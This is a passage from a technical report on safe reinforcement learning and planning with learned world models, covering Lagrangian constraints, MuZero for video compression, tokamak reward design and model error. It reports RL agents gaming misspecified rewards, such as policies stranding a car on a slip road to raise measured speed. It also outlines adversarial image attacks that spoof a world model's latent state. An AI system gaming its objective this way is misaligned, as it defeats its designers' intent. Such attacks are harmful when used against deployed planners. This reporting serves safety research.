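Instead of giving clearance a weight, the designers can state a limit. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, a reinforcement learning problem with one or more costs alongside the reward:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return of the policy π, J_c is its expected total cost and d is the limit. If the cost in the example is 1 minus the clearance score and the limit is 0.5, plan A has a cost of 0.8, so of the two plans, only B satisfies the limit.

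Most learning algorithms cannot apply a limit directly, so researchers turn it into a penalty whose size changes during training:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm adds η(J_c − d) to λ, where η is a step size, and resets λ to 0 if the result is negative. The multiplier therefore rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while there is room to spare.

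In the example, plan A scores 1.0 − 0.3λ and plan B scores 0.7 + 0.2λ, so B scores higher once λ exceeds 0.6. With λ starting at 0 and η = 0.8, the policy chooses A three times, which raises λ to 0.72, and then switches to B. B satisfies the constraint with slack, so λ falls to 0.56 and the policy returns to A. After that, it repeats a five-round cycle, choosing A twice and B three times.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, described this kind of oscillation in much larger problems and pointed out that it makes agents break the limit during training. They noticed that the usual update is what control engineers call integral control, which reacts only to accumulated error. They added terms for the present error and its rate of change, which damped the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian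 Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the overall disturbance and treats both earlier updates as special cases, though its experiments are all in simulation.

According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the agent breaks the limit if the multiplier is too small and learns slowly if it starts too large. No single value suits every task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for the largest multiplier that left agents with more than 75% of the return they earned with no penalty. That multiplier was 1 in a simple navigation task, 10 in two other tasks and 30 in two more.

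Better tuning does not fix a more basic weakness, which is that the limit applies to the average cost, while for a car the worst 1% of drives matters more. In the five-round cycle above, the average cost is exactly 0.5, so the policy meets the limit, yet in two rounds out of five the car passes the van with a clearance of 0.2. This mixture is the best policy under an average limit, because its mean progress is 0.82, compared with 0.70 for always choosing B. *Sauté RL* (2022) reports the same pattern in a simulated driving task. Under the method of Stooke and colleagues, the average safety cost was 13.7, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of 83 or more. Sauté RL, which includes the remaining safety budget in the state the agent observes, had an average cost of 0.22 and a 99th percentile of zero.

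Planning with a model under a cost limit requires predicting cost as well as reward. *SafeDreamer* (2023) uses a Lagrange multiplier both when planning and when training a policy in a learned world model, partly to balance errors in the predicted costs against errors in the long-term estimates. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) trains a safety critic, a network that estimates future cost, before deployment and uses it to cut unsafe branches from a Monte Carlo tree search. It earned more reward than earlier methods by working closer to the limit, and it was less likely to break the limit when the planner's model differed from the real environment.

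### The same rules with a wrong prediction

All of these rules use the predicted scores without checking their accuracy. Suppose the learned model's training data has few cases of a car passing a van this closely, and the model predicts a clearance of 0.8 for plan A when the true value is 0.2.

| Rule | Plan A, true clearance | Plan B | Plan A, predicted clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
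| Product | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Smooth minimum, β = −5 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Limit, clearance at least 0.5 | breaks it | keeps it | seems to keep it |

With the wrong prediction, every rule leads to plan A, because no combination rule can correct a wrong prediction. The error has a larger effect under the stricter rules, which are more sensitive to clearance. An error of 0.6 in clearance adds 0.18 to the weighted sum but 0.60 to the product.

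Predicting the objectives separately helps engineers locate errors. A model like MuZero's, trained only on the combined reward, would output 0.85 for plan A, and after a near miss the engineers would learn only that 0.85 was wrong. If the model also predicted clearance, they could see where the error was.

### MuZero against its own past

The best-documented use of MuZero outside games is in video compression. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained it to control libvpx, the open-source software that compresses much of YouTube's video. For each frame, MuZero chooses a quantisation parameter, a whole number from 0 to 255, where lower numbers keep more detail and use more bits. It is meant to produce the best picture that fits the user's target bitrate, here between 256 and 768 kilobits per second.

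Planning matters in this task because all the frames share a limited number of bits. If a video opens with a person talking and ends with a sports highlight, a controller that uses too many bits on the opening has few left for the highlight, which needs them more. The researchers modeled the task as a constrained Markov decision process. The reward is the picture quality of the finished video, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the average squared difference between the compressed and original pixels. The cost is the bitrate. The controller receives both only after the last frame, and the discount factor γ is 1, so the choice for the first frame counts as much as the choice for the last.

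*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* first tried a Lagrange multiplier. Some videos are much harder to fit under a target bitrate than others, so the right multiplier varies with both the video and the target. Getting one stable version of the agent took several sweeps of settings. For the same PSNR, it used 256% more bits than libvpx's own controller. It came within 5% of the target in only 0.68% of cases, exceeded it by more than 5% in about a quarter, and left more than 5% of the budget unused in nearly all the rest. This was a single version of one Lagrangian method, without the damping terms of Stooke and colleagues. A better version might have done better, but damping would not have provided a separate multiplier for each video.

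Their alternative was self-competition, in which the agent tries to beat its own record. For every pair of a training video and a target bitrate, the program keeps moving averages of the agent's past PSNR (P_EMA) and past overshoot (O_EMA), which is the bitrate minus the target. After each new attempt it computes

Return = sgn(P − P_EMA) · 1[O ≤ 0 and O_EMA ≤ 0] − sgn(max(O, 0) − max(O_EMA, 0))

Here sgn gives +1, 0 or −1, and the bracket is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent's past attempts at a clip overshot the target by 20 kilobits per second on average. An attempt that overshoots by 5 returns +1, regardless of picture quality. Once the average is under the target, an attempt that overshoots at all returns −1, and one that stays under returns +1 only if its PSNR beats the average. The agent therefore learns to meet the target before it learns to improve the picture.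 As the averages improve, +1 becomes harder to earn.

Mandhane and colleagues show that a Lagrangian method with λ fixed at 1 would give this same return if the problem were rewritten in terms of wins and losses against the record. Every video is then scored on the same scale, from −1 to +1, so one multiplier is enough for all of them.

The method takes a lot of computing. The agent has to compress each video at each target several times before the average is meaningful, and with 20,000 training videos and five targets there were 100,000 pairs, each with two averages to maintain. Pooling past results from all problems into one threshold takes less computing, but *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (2023) describes its weakness, which is that one threshold cannot distinguish an easy problem from a hard one. The reward also records only a win or a loss, not its size, and this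 is a more serious drawback for a car than for a video. If past attempts had no overshoot, an overshoot of 1 kilobit and one of 100 both return −1. A controller trained this way on clearance would get the same reward for brushing a mirror as for a head-on collision.

The reward is also a single number for a whole video. As with MuZero in games with sparse rewards, training on it does little to make the latent state represent what happens between the first and last frames. The researchers therefore trained the network to also predict the PSNR and number of bits of the last compressed frame, and the final PSNR and bitrate of the whole video. They found these auxiliary losses crucial for learning a model that the tree search could use. Engineers can also check these predictions against measured values.

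The agent was tested on 3,062 five-second clips, at nine targets each. An augmented version replaced the PSNR in the comparison with PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot, which rewards the agent for saving bits when it cannot improve the picture. The first three rows of the table give the average change in bitrate relative to libvpx at equal quality, under three measures of quality.

| | libvpx | MuZero | Augmented MuZero |
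|---|---|---|---|
| Bitrate at equal PSNR | – | −4.72% | −6.28% |
| Bitrate at equal SSIM | – | −3.68% | −5.11% |
| Bitrate at equal VMAF | – | −0.53% | −1.88% |
| Exceeds the target | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |
| Exceeds it by more than 5% | 6.13% | 2.04% | 2.25% |
| Within 5% of the target | 71.34% | 84.14% | 70.12% |

The agent kept to the limit far more often than libvpx did and still saved bits. The saving is smaller when quality is measured by SSIM instead of PSNR, the measure used in the reward, and most of it disappears under VMAF. SSIM and VMAF are designed to match viewers' perception more closely than PSNR does, so viewers benefited less than the headline figure suggests.

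The agent did not search during these tests because rate control has to be fast. At each frame, it chose the value to which its policy network gave the highest probability. The learned model and its 200 simulations per decision were used only to train the policy, so the results are evidence about MuZero as a way to train a policy but provide little evidence about how it behaves when it plans live.

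YouTube then used the system. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average bitrate reduction of 4% on part of the site's live traffic, and DeepMind (2023) gave the same figure. Kahn (2022), in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*, reported that the system was running on most of the site's videos but had trouble with slideshows. It often gave more bits to the transitions, where the pixels change, and too few to the slides that people were trying to read. YouTube's engineers fixed this with hard-coded rules. The reward contained no term for what viewers look at, but people noticed the omission and nobody was harmed.

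### Two reward designs for fusion

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, in place. Its controller must manage the plasma's current, position and shape together, and losing control of any one of them can end the experiment. The two reward designs below were used to train policies on physics simulators, so the predictions came from a known model rather than a learned one.

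In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a network at DeepMind to command all 19 control coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. For each objective, a formula turns the difference between target and measurement into a quality score from 0 to 1. The formula still gives the learner a signal when the error is large and rewards precision when it is small. A weighted geometric mean (a product with exponents) or a type of smooth minimum then combines the scores. Both are most sensitive to the worst score. A second of perfect control earns 100 points, and leaving the permitted region ends the episode with a large negative reward. The researchers also forbade some regions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate.

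The researchers deliberately left the reward loose about how to reach the targets. When the reward covered only a plasma's position and current, the policy settled on a rounder plasma, which does not have the vertical instability of an elongated one. This was a good solution that nobody had specified. Other problems needed an explicit term. The power supplies sometimes stuck when a coil's current changed direction, so the researchers added a penalty for currents near zero, and the policy learned to increase the voltage as the current crossed zero.

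A reward that improves accuracy in simulation may not do so on the real machine. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up on the same tokamak, shaped the reward to make the plasma boundary more accurate. This improved accuracy in simulation, where the shape error was 0.178, but the error on TCV was 0.863. An updated controller without the shaped reward had a slightly lower error on TCV, 0.698. Both improved on the earlier controller's 1.209.

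Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, took on a harder task for EAST, a tokamak in China. Their controller starts with a small plasma touching the inner wall, raises its current and density, and detaches it from the wall into a diverted shape, in which the magnetic field steers the exhaust to a chosen place. Each error d becomes a score 1/(1 + (d/γₖ)²), where γₖ is the error that gives a score of one half (50 kiloamperes for the plasma current). The researchers combined the scores using the smooth minimum with β = −5. They rejected a weighted sum because it would let the policy trade one objective for another.

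A smooth minimum alone would not have produced the detachment. A controller can receive a good reward by holding a stable plasma against the wall indefinitely, whereas detaching is risky and adds objectives that can only lower the minimum. The researchers therefore added 1 to the reward at every step after detachment. The smooth minimum never exceeds 1, so the reward for a detached plasma with poor tracking is at least as high as for a perfectly controlled one on the wall.

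The policy earned the bonus but controlled the plasma's shape less accurately. Around the transition it stretched the plasma much faster than the target called for and made it larger, and nearly every trained version did the same. Adishchev and colleagues accept that the bonus weakened the incentive to meet the other objectives, but suggest that a smooth transition may need a special shape. Both explanations could be true, and only training without the bonus, or with a smaller one, would separate them. The scoring and termination settings probably contributed. The boundary score falls to one half at an error of 0.6 metres, but the episode ends at 0.2 metres, where the score is still about 0.9. The boundary could therefore seldom be the worst objective, so the smooth minimum, which puts pressure only on the worst, gave the policy little reason to improve it.

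In 1,024 test scenarios, the controller formed the diverted shape in 86% and held it to the end in 58%. For target currents above 300 kiloamperes, these figures fell to 59% and 28%. The tests used the simulator in which the controller had trained. The researchers offer it as a tool for designing experiments and say it is not yet accurate enough to control the machine directly.

### Rewards that got the weights wrong

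Evidence that people choose weights badly predates most of these designs. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning. They compared the total reward for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with the total for staying parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher total.

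They then asked how often a policy could crash before the reward would rate it below staying parked. If p is the probability of arriving safely, the break-even point is where

G(parked) = p · G(arrives) + (1 − p) · G(crashes)

and G is the total reward. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than their estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety is not a fair standard. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

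The reward in this report's van example, +1 for each good step and −100 for a collision, fails the same test. Without discounting, which Knox and colleagues also left out, a ten-minute drive scores 6,000 points, a drive that ends in a crash halfway scores 2,900, and a parked car scores nothing. For parking to score higher than a drive with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, the collision penalty would have to be about 6 billion. In MuZero's search, a penalty that large would shrink the differences between all other plans to almost nothing. This is a good reason to take collisions out of the sum and treat them as a constraint.

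Knox and colleagues discuss the usual argument for lenient penalties, that an untrained agent facing a huge penalty learns never to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent's driving improves, somewhat like a Lagrange multiplier on a fixed schedule.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how more capable learners behave when the reward is wrong. They built nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic and insulin dosing, and trained policies of increasing size on them. In five of the nine cases, the intended reward fell as the faulty one rose, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. One motorway simulation rewarded average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Small networks learned to merge with a slight disturbance to the traffic. Larger ones stopped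 their car on the slip road, which left its passengers stuck there but meant that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down.

Wrong weights were the mildest fault in their results. Only one of the four misweighted rewards led to this outcome, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places. Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, and one misweighted reward that had looked harmless, in an Atari game, did damage after longer training. Still, this ranking fits the compression study, where the agent met its bitrate limit and the problems came from what PSNR and the slideshow reward left out.

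*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from the sanity checks of Knox and colleagues, which people have to apply by hand and which become impractical in complex traffic. One check, whether the reward ranks a parked car above one that crashes, takes only a minute, and CaRL's reward fails it. A car that crashes halfway along the route earns 50 points for progress and loses 1 for the collision, so it scores 49 points more than a car that never moves. Jaeger and colleagues kept the collision penalty small so that a policy early in training would not learn to stay still. They point out that the best possible policy under their reward, which completes the route with no infractions, is also the best under the benchmark, but this does not ensure that the reward ranks imperfect policies correctly.

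## How accurate learned models are where the planner uses them

Even a reward that ranks every outcome correctly can lead to bad decisions if the model predicts the wrong outcomes. Developers usually report a model's average prediction error on held-out data, which are recordings not used in training. That average may not reflect the model's accuracy during planning, when the planner compares a few plans from one starting point, looks several steps ahead, and often considers actions that are rare in the recordings.

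Suppose engineers test two models of the car on 10,000 recorded moments by having each predict where the car will be three seconds later. One model is wrong by 10 centimetres every time. The other is wrong by 5 centimetres in 9,990 cases and by 20 metres in the remaining ten, the only cases of hard braking. Its average error is only 7 centimetres, but it cannot predict whether the car will stop before it reaches the van.

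### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Developers train the model to make the recorded next states as probable as possible, whereas the controller looks for the highest reward, and nothing in the training connects the two objectives. The researchers trained 1,000 models of Cart Pole and 2,400 of Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and measured the reward that a planner earned with each. On recordings of expert control, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, although the scatter was wide. The researchers found no clear trend when they scored the models on data spread over the whole range of states.

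They also tracked Cart Pole models during training and found that the reward peaked while the error on held-out data was still falling. A developer who trains until that error stops falling may therefore end up with a worse controller.

In another experiment, they started from a Cart Pole model whose controller earned a reward of 176. They adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood of the held-out data. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a model can fit held-out data well and still produce a bad controller, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

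A theorem justifies training for average accuracy, and its terms also explain why the average is not enough. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that amounts to this:

|J_model(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ C√ε_m + 2C√ε_π, where C = √2 · γ · R_max / (1−γ)²

J_model(π) is the return the model predicts for a policy π, J_real(π) is the return π would actually earn, and R_max is the largest possible reward in one step. Both ε terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. The model's error, ε_m, is averaged over the states and actions of the policy that collected the data, and ε_π is an upper bound on how far π departs from that policy in any state. A planner is meant to improve on the recorded behaviour, which increases ε_π, and making the model more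 accurate on the recorded data does not reduce ε_π.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100, but C is about 14,000. For model error to contribute only 10 to the bound, ε_m would have to be about 0.0000005. Real errors are usually much smaller than this worst-case bound allows, but the theorem cannot be used to certify a controller with a horizon this long.

As a simple remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave training examples more weight the closer they lie to the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Models trained too close to that trajectory also did worse, because a real controller strays from it. Wei and colleagues collected 46 papers with other remedies. Some correct for the difference between the training data and the situations that the policy reaches, and some treat learning the model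 and learning the policy as one inference problem. Others make the planner differentiable, so that training can adjust the model directly to increase reward. The most common remedy is value equivalence, the basis of MuZero's model.

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the expected return. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones. The model learns to produce transitions that the classifier takes for real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the classifier can still detect the simulation. An algorithm loosely based on this bound performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

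The mismatch persists in recent models. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compares models with the same total error distributed differently over the parts of the state. Their planning success differed sharply and closely followed the error on the parts that affect the decision, and the ranking of the models could change with the task. A car model that is good enough for lane keeping may therefore be poor for stopping, and a single accuracy figure will not show this. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduces LeWorldModel, a latent world model, on a navigation task. Of the three saved versions it tested, the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst planner. Possibly a more accurate model gives the planner a sharper picture of the cost, so the planner chooses near-maximal actions, which its cost does not penalise until the end of the plan.

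Some errors also leave the ranking of plans unchanged. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) split the error of latent models into a part common to all candidate plans from a given start and a part that differs between plans. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the part that differs improved the choice of plans more than correcting only the common part, although it left more total error. If a model places the car 3 metres too far back whatever the car does, the ranking may well stay the same, but an error in the difference between braking now and braking in half a second can reverse it. The common error still matters when plans must meet a fixed limit, because 3 metres can make a collision look like a safe stop.

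### Where MuZero's model is accurate

MuZero's training should reduce the mismatch, since it fits the model only to rewards, values and search results. Jinke He and colleagues measured how much it does so in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given starting state and sequence of actions, they compared the model's predicted discounted rewards with those from the environment.

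The easiest test used the agent's own policy, which had produced the training data. Predictions over short horizons were almost exact, but the error grew with each step up to the model's training horizon of 10 steps (5 in Breakout). MuZero's model is therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy on which it has the most data.

They then evaluated every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error grew as sequences became less likely, in all three tasks and throughout training. This pattern became clearer as training went on, possibly because a well-trained agent varies its actions less.

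An agent improves by finding policies it does not yet follow, so the researchers also used the model from each stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. If the model predicts a poor result for a better policy, a deeper search will not find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

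To find out how useful such a model is to a planner, they ran Monte Carlo tree search in the learned model and in the true one, each with the policy prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. They replaced MuZero's value network with random play inside the model so that the network could not compensate for the model's faults. With the uniform prior, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did far worse than search in the true model. With the policy prior and enough simulations, planning in the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning in the true model did. In Breakout, planning in the learned model never beat the prior.

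He et al. conclude that the policy prior helps partly by keeping the search on familiar action sequences, where the model is more accurate. A direct check in Cart Pole supports this: simulated paths had smaller value errors under the policy prior than under the uniform one. However, the check covers only one stage of training in the simplest of the three tasks. They also warn that their results may not carry over to variants with extra losses, such as EfficientZero.

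For a car this is only partly reassuring, because the van may require a manoeuvre that the prior makes the search seldom try.

### Search with a learned model and with a perfect one

MuZero's results in Go seem to contradict these findings. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches improved its play as much as they improved the play of AlphaZero, which used the true rules. In Atari, the gains stopped at about 100 simulations, and the average score dropped slightly with much larger searches.

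The Go comparison is between two complete agents, each with its own networks. It shows that MuZero as a whole did not play worse for having to learn the rules, but it does not measure the model on its own. MuZero also had its policy prior and value network in these tests, whereas He and colleagues removed one or both.

Hamrick and colleagues isolated the model's effect more directly by replacing it with the real simulator in the search of a trained MuZero, leaving the other networks unchanged. With the learned model, searching at test time scored 7.4 percentage points higher than not searching. Raising the budget to 625 simulations brought the median score to 4.7 points below the ordinary MuZero, possibly because model errors add up. With the real simulator, the median gain was only about 2 points at budgets of 25, 125 and 625 simulations. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the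 simulator also contains information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

A perfect model helped so little partly because the other networks have errors too. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the prior and tries every action. Performance collapsed with both the learned model and the real simulator. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has five actions, so five simulations try each once. Choosing the action with the highest value did much worse than following the policy network. With a perfect simulator, the value network is the only learned part this search uses, so its values must be unreliable after actions that the agent rarely takes.

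Planning with a poor model can also be worse than not planning. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports a small test in which looking three steps ahead scored 7.5 with either the true model or a model made of generated code. A simple rule without a model scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. Looking two steps ahead with a language model as the simulator scored 0.0, but formatting faults may account for part of this failure, because the program treated any reply it could not parse as "nothing changes".

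### Drift in the latent state

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked inside small MuZero agents trained on Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill. They computed the latent states along a successful run in two ways. In one they encoded every real observation, and in the other they encoded only the first and then applied the dynamics network again and again. The two paths, which MuZero's loss never compares, separated and occupied different regions of the latent space, and the researchers saw this repeatedly across experiments.

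The agents could nevertheless act on the drifting states. In a "blindfold" test, an agent received the true observation only at fixed intervals and relied on its model in between. All the agents solved the task with one observation every 10 steps, although they had trained on predictions only 3 steps long. One variant, trained with an extra term that pulls the two paths together, solved it with one observation every 200 steps. These results come from a single run per variant, in a task whose true state is only a position and a speed. The extra term also sped up learning in Mountain Car but made no difference in Cart Pole, where rewards are frequent.

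Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder to MuZero to view its latent states as images. In Go on a small board and in Gomoku, a game of five in a row, the decoded boards still matched the real game after long simulations, with some mistakes. In three Atari games, moving objects blurred or disappeared, and the predictions no longer matched the game beyond five steps, the length used in training.

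One explanation for how MuZero copes with value errors is that its search averages values. In Go, some values were too high and others too low, so averages over 15 or 30 steps were more accurate than single values. In Pong, the errors were in the same direction, so averaging did not reduce them, though they stayed within a limited range. With thousands of simulations, play continued to improve in Go and Gomoku but got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

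This largely explains why the results in Go and Lunar Lander seem to conflict. MuZero's predictions are good for a few steps along lines that the agent often plays. In Go, a strong policy network keeps the search on such lines, and averaging cancels many of the remaining errors. In Lunar Lander, He and colleagues removed the policy prior, and the search reached states with little data. In Atari, search adds little at test time partly because the trained policy network already contains most of what the search would find. Averaging cannot remove an error common to all the simulated paths, which matters for safety. If a model represents stopped vans as open road, every path on which the car holds its speed contains that mistake, however many simulations are run.

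### Current models against real machines

Models that predict video allow a more direct test, because people can compare the prediction with a recording. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, recorded 335 episodes in which robots and human hands picked fruit, hung up towels, poured water and pulled drawers. They gave seven video models the first image and the recorded actions, let each model generate the rest, and compared the result with the recording. About 40% of the attempts failed in the episodes that people controlled, so the test can expose a model that always predicts success.

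The table gives results for 100 episodes of about two minutes with one type of robot. "Outcome" is the percentage of checks the prediction passed on the result of each attempt, such as whether the gripper holds the cup. "Motion" is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the predicted paths of the robot and the objects match the real ones.

| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, whole episode | Motion, first 30 s | Motion, whole episode |
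|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 54 | 38 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 57 | 29 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 54 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 67 | 25 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 81 | 73 |

All the models got worse over time. Even the best, GE-Sim 2.0, failed about 40% of the outcome checks over whole episodes while tracking the motion fairly well. In a typical mistake, the predicted video shows the gripper moving correctly and picking up the fruit, when the real gripper closed on nothing. In a separate test with actions chosen by a trained policy, IRASim predicted outcomes slightly better than GE-Sim 2.0 (62 against 57), although its motion score was far lower (52 against 79). A planner chooses between outcomes, so a motion score alone would be a poor basis for choosing its model.

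The benchmark is harsh in that the models run for up to two minutes without receiving a new image, while a controller that replans at every step needs good predictions for only a few seconds. The results from long runs matter more for developers who train or test policies entirely inside a model. An AI system judged the outcomes, but the rankings based on its scores agreed with human judgement in 88% to 93% of comparisons.

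GE-Sim 2.0 may lead because it receives the robot's actions as a map of positions aligned with the image, though Duan and colleagues point out that the models differ in many other ways. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which develops video models for evaluating robot policies, supports this explanation. Supplying the actions as a spatial map raised the paper's measure of trajectory accuracy to 0.26, while cross-attention, a common alternative, barely improved on a plain image-to-video model.

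Models follow a command more easily than they predict its consequences. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) tests video models that a user can steer. Their average accuracy in following the commanded action was 85.2% in 15-second videos and 79.6% in 60-second ones. It was 86.9% when the command stayed the same and 81.2% when it changed twice. The best model, LingBot-World 2.0, reached 94.1% at 60 seconds. The measure gives credit for partly correct actions, so a model can score high and still often get the complete action wrong.

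Planners that compare predicted embeddings with a goal image, as V-JEPA 2 does, can fail for reasons other than inaccurate predictions. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) looks for the cause by using the planner's own scoring function to score the expert's action sequence that led to the goal image. If the expert's plan scores better than the planner's, the search missed a good plan. If the planner's failed plan scores better, the scoring is wrong and more search will not help. Scoring was at fault in Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and for two models trained on real-robot data and tested in a simulated kitchen. In a block-pushing task, storing the models at lower numerical precision was enough to turn their failures into scoring failures. Engineers often reduce precision to fit a network on a vehicle's computer, so they would need to repeat their planning tests on the lower-precision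 version.

*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) further divides the scoring failures by cause. It runs 128 candidate plans from each state in a simulator and checks whether the planner would have chosen well given their true outcomes. If so, the model's prediction caused the failure. Otherwise, the distance to the goal in embedding space ranks even the true outcomes wrongly, and a perfect model would not fix the choice.

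### Inputs that someone has altered

In all these tests the model starts from a genuine observation, but an attacker could change the camera image. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes this attack on models that consist of an encoder and a predictor. The attacker adjusts an image until the encoder gives it the same latent state as some other scene, and the predictor then simulates the future from that scene. If an attacker made the image of the van produce the latent state of an empty road, every plan would start from an empty road. A better predictor or a longer search would not help, because the predictions could already be accurate for that road. According to the paper, changes to the image can also distort how the network represents the actions.

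Planners that, like V-JEPA 2, take a photograph of the goal as input can also be attacked through that photograph. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) reports that changes to the goal image too small for a person to notice derail planning in LeWorldModel.

Parmar measured whether a model's memory makes such disturbances worse. The experiment slightly altered the first image and compared the error in the latent state one step later with the error in a model that encodes each image afresh, without memory. The error was 2.26 times as large in one recurrent model but 0.65 times as large in a simplified model with random latent states, where memory weakened the disturbance. Fine-tuning on altered images reduced the effect in the recurrent model by 59.5%. These figures come from a small demonstration and describe a single step, while a planner chains many. Parmar also cites an attack on driving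 world models that raised planning error by about 20% while the generated scenes still looked realistic. In a test on a trained DreamerV3, altered inputs changed the agent's actions, but that alone does not show that it performed worse.

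## How planning turns model error into wrong decisions

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, so a model error that raises a plan's score also makes the planner more likely to pick it. If the planner picked plans at random, the model's errors would do limited damage, because it would pick underrated plans about as often as overrated ones.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

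Suppose the car's planner compares ten plans, each truly worth 50 points. The model's score for each plan has its own random error, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation (σ) of 10 points. The scores are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which averages about 65 because the largest of ten such errors averages about 1.5σ. That plan is still worth only 50 points. With 100 plans the highest score averages about 75 (2.5σ too high), and with 1,000 plans about 82 (3.2σ too high).

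*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the paper's simplest example, in which the best-looking of three equally good options is overrated by 0.85σ on average. The individual estimates are unbiased, so the bias comes entirely from choosing the highest.

Plans usually do differ in quality, and then searching more of them helps. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies language models that repeatedly adopt the best-scoring change to themselves, gives a formula that applies to planners too:

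overrating = (1 − h²) · s · κ_K

Here s is the spread of the predicted scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between plans, and κ_K is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The last column of the table assumes that the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, so h² is one half.

| Plans compared | Overrating if all plans are equally good | True advantage over the average plan, and also the overrating, if true values vary as much as the errors |
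|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.09σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 1.77σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 2.29σ |

In the last column, a longer search finds a better plan, but the error in its predicted score grows just as fast. This error does little harm if the planner only has to rank plans. It matters more if the plan must also keep to a limit, such as half a metre of clearance, because the chosen plan is the one most likely to have an overly optimistic prediction. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the simulated figures in their paper and again found that the overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

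Model error can cause a wrong decision even when the planner compares only two plans. Suppose the car keeps its current plan unless a new one scores higher, and the new plan is truly 10 points worse. With σ = 10, the car switches about 16% of the time. When it switches, the new plan's score is on average 15 points too high.

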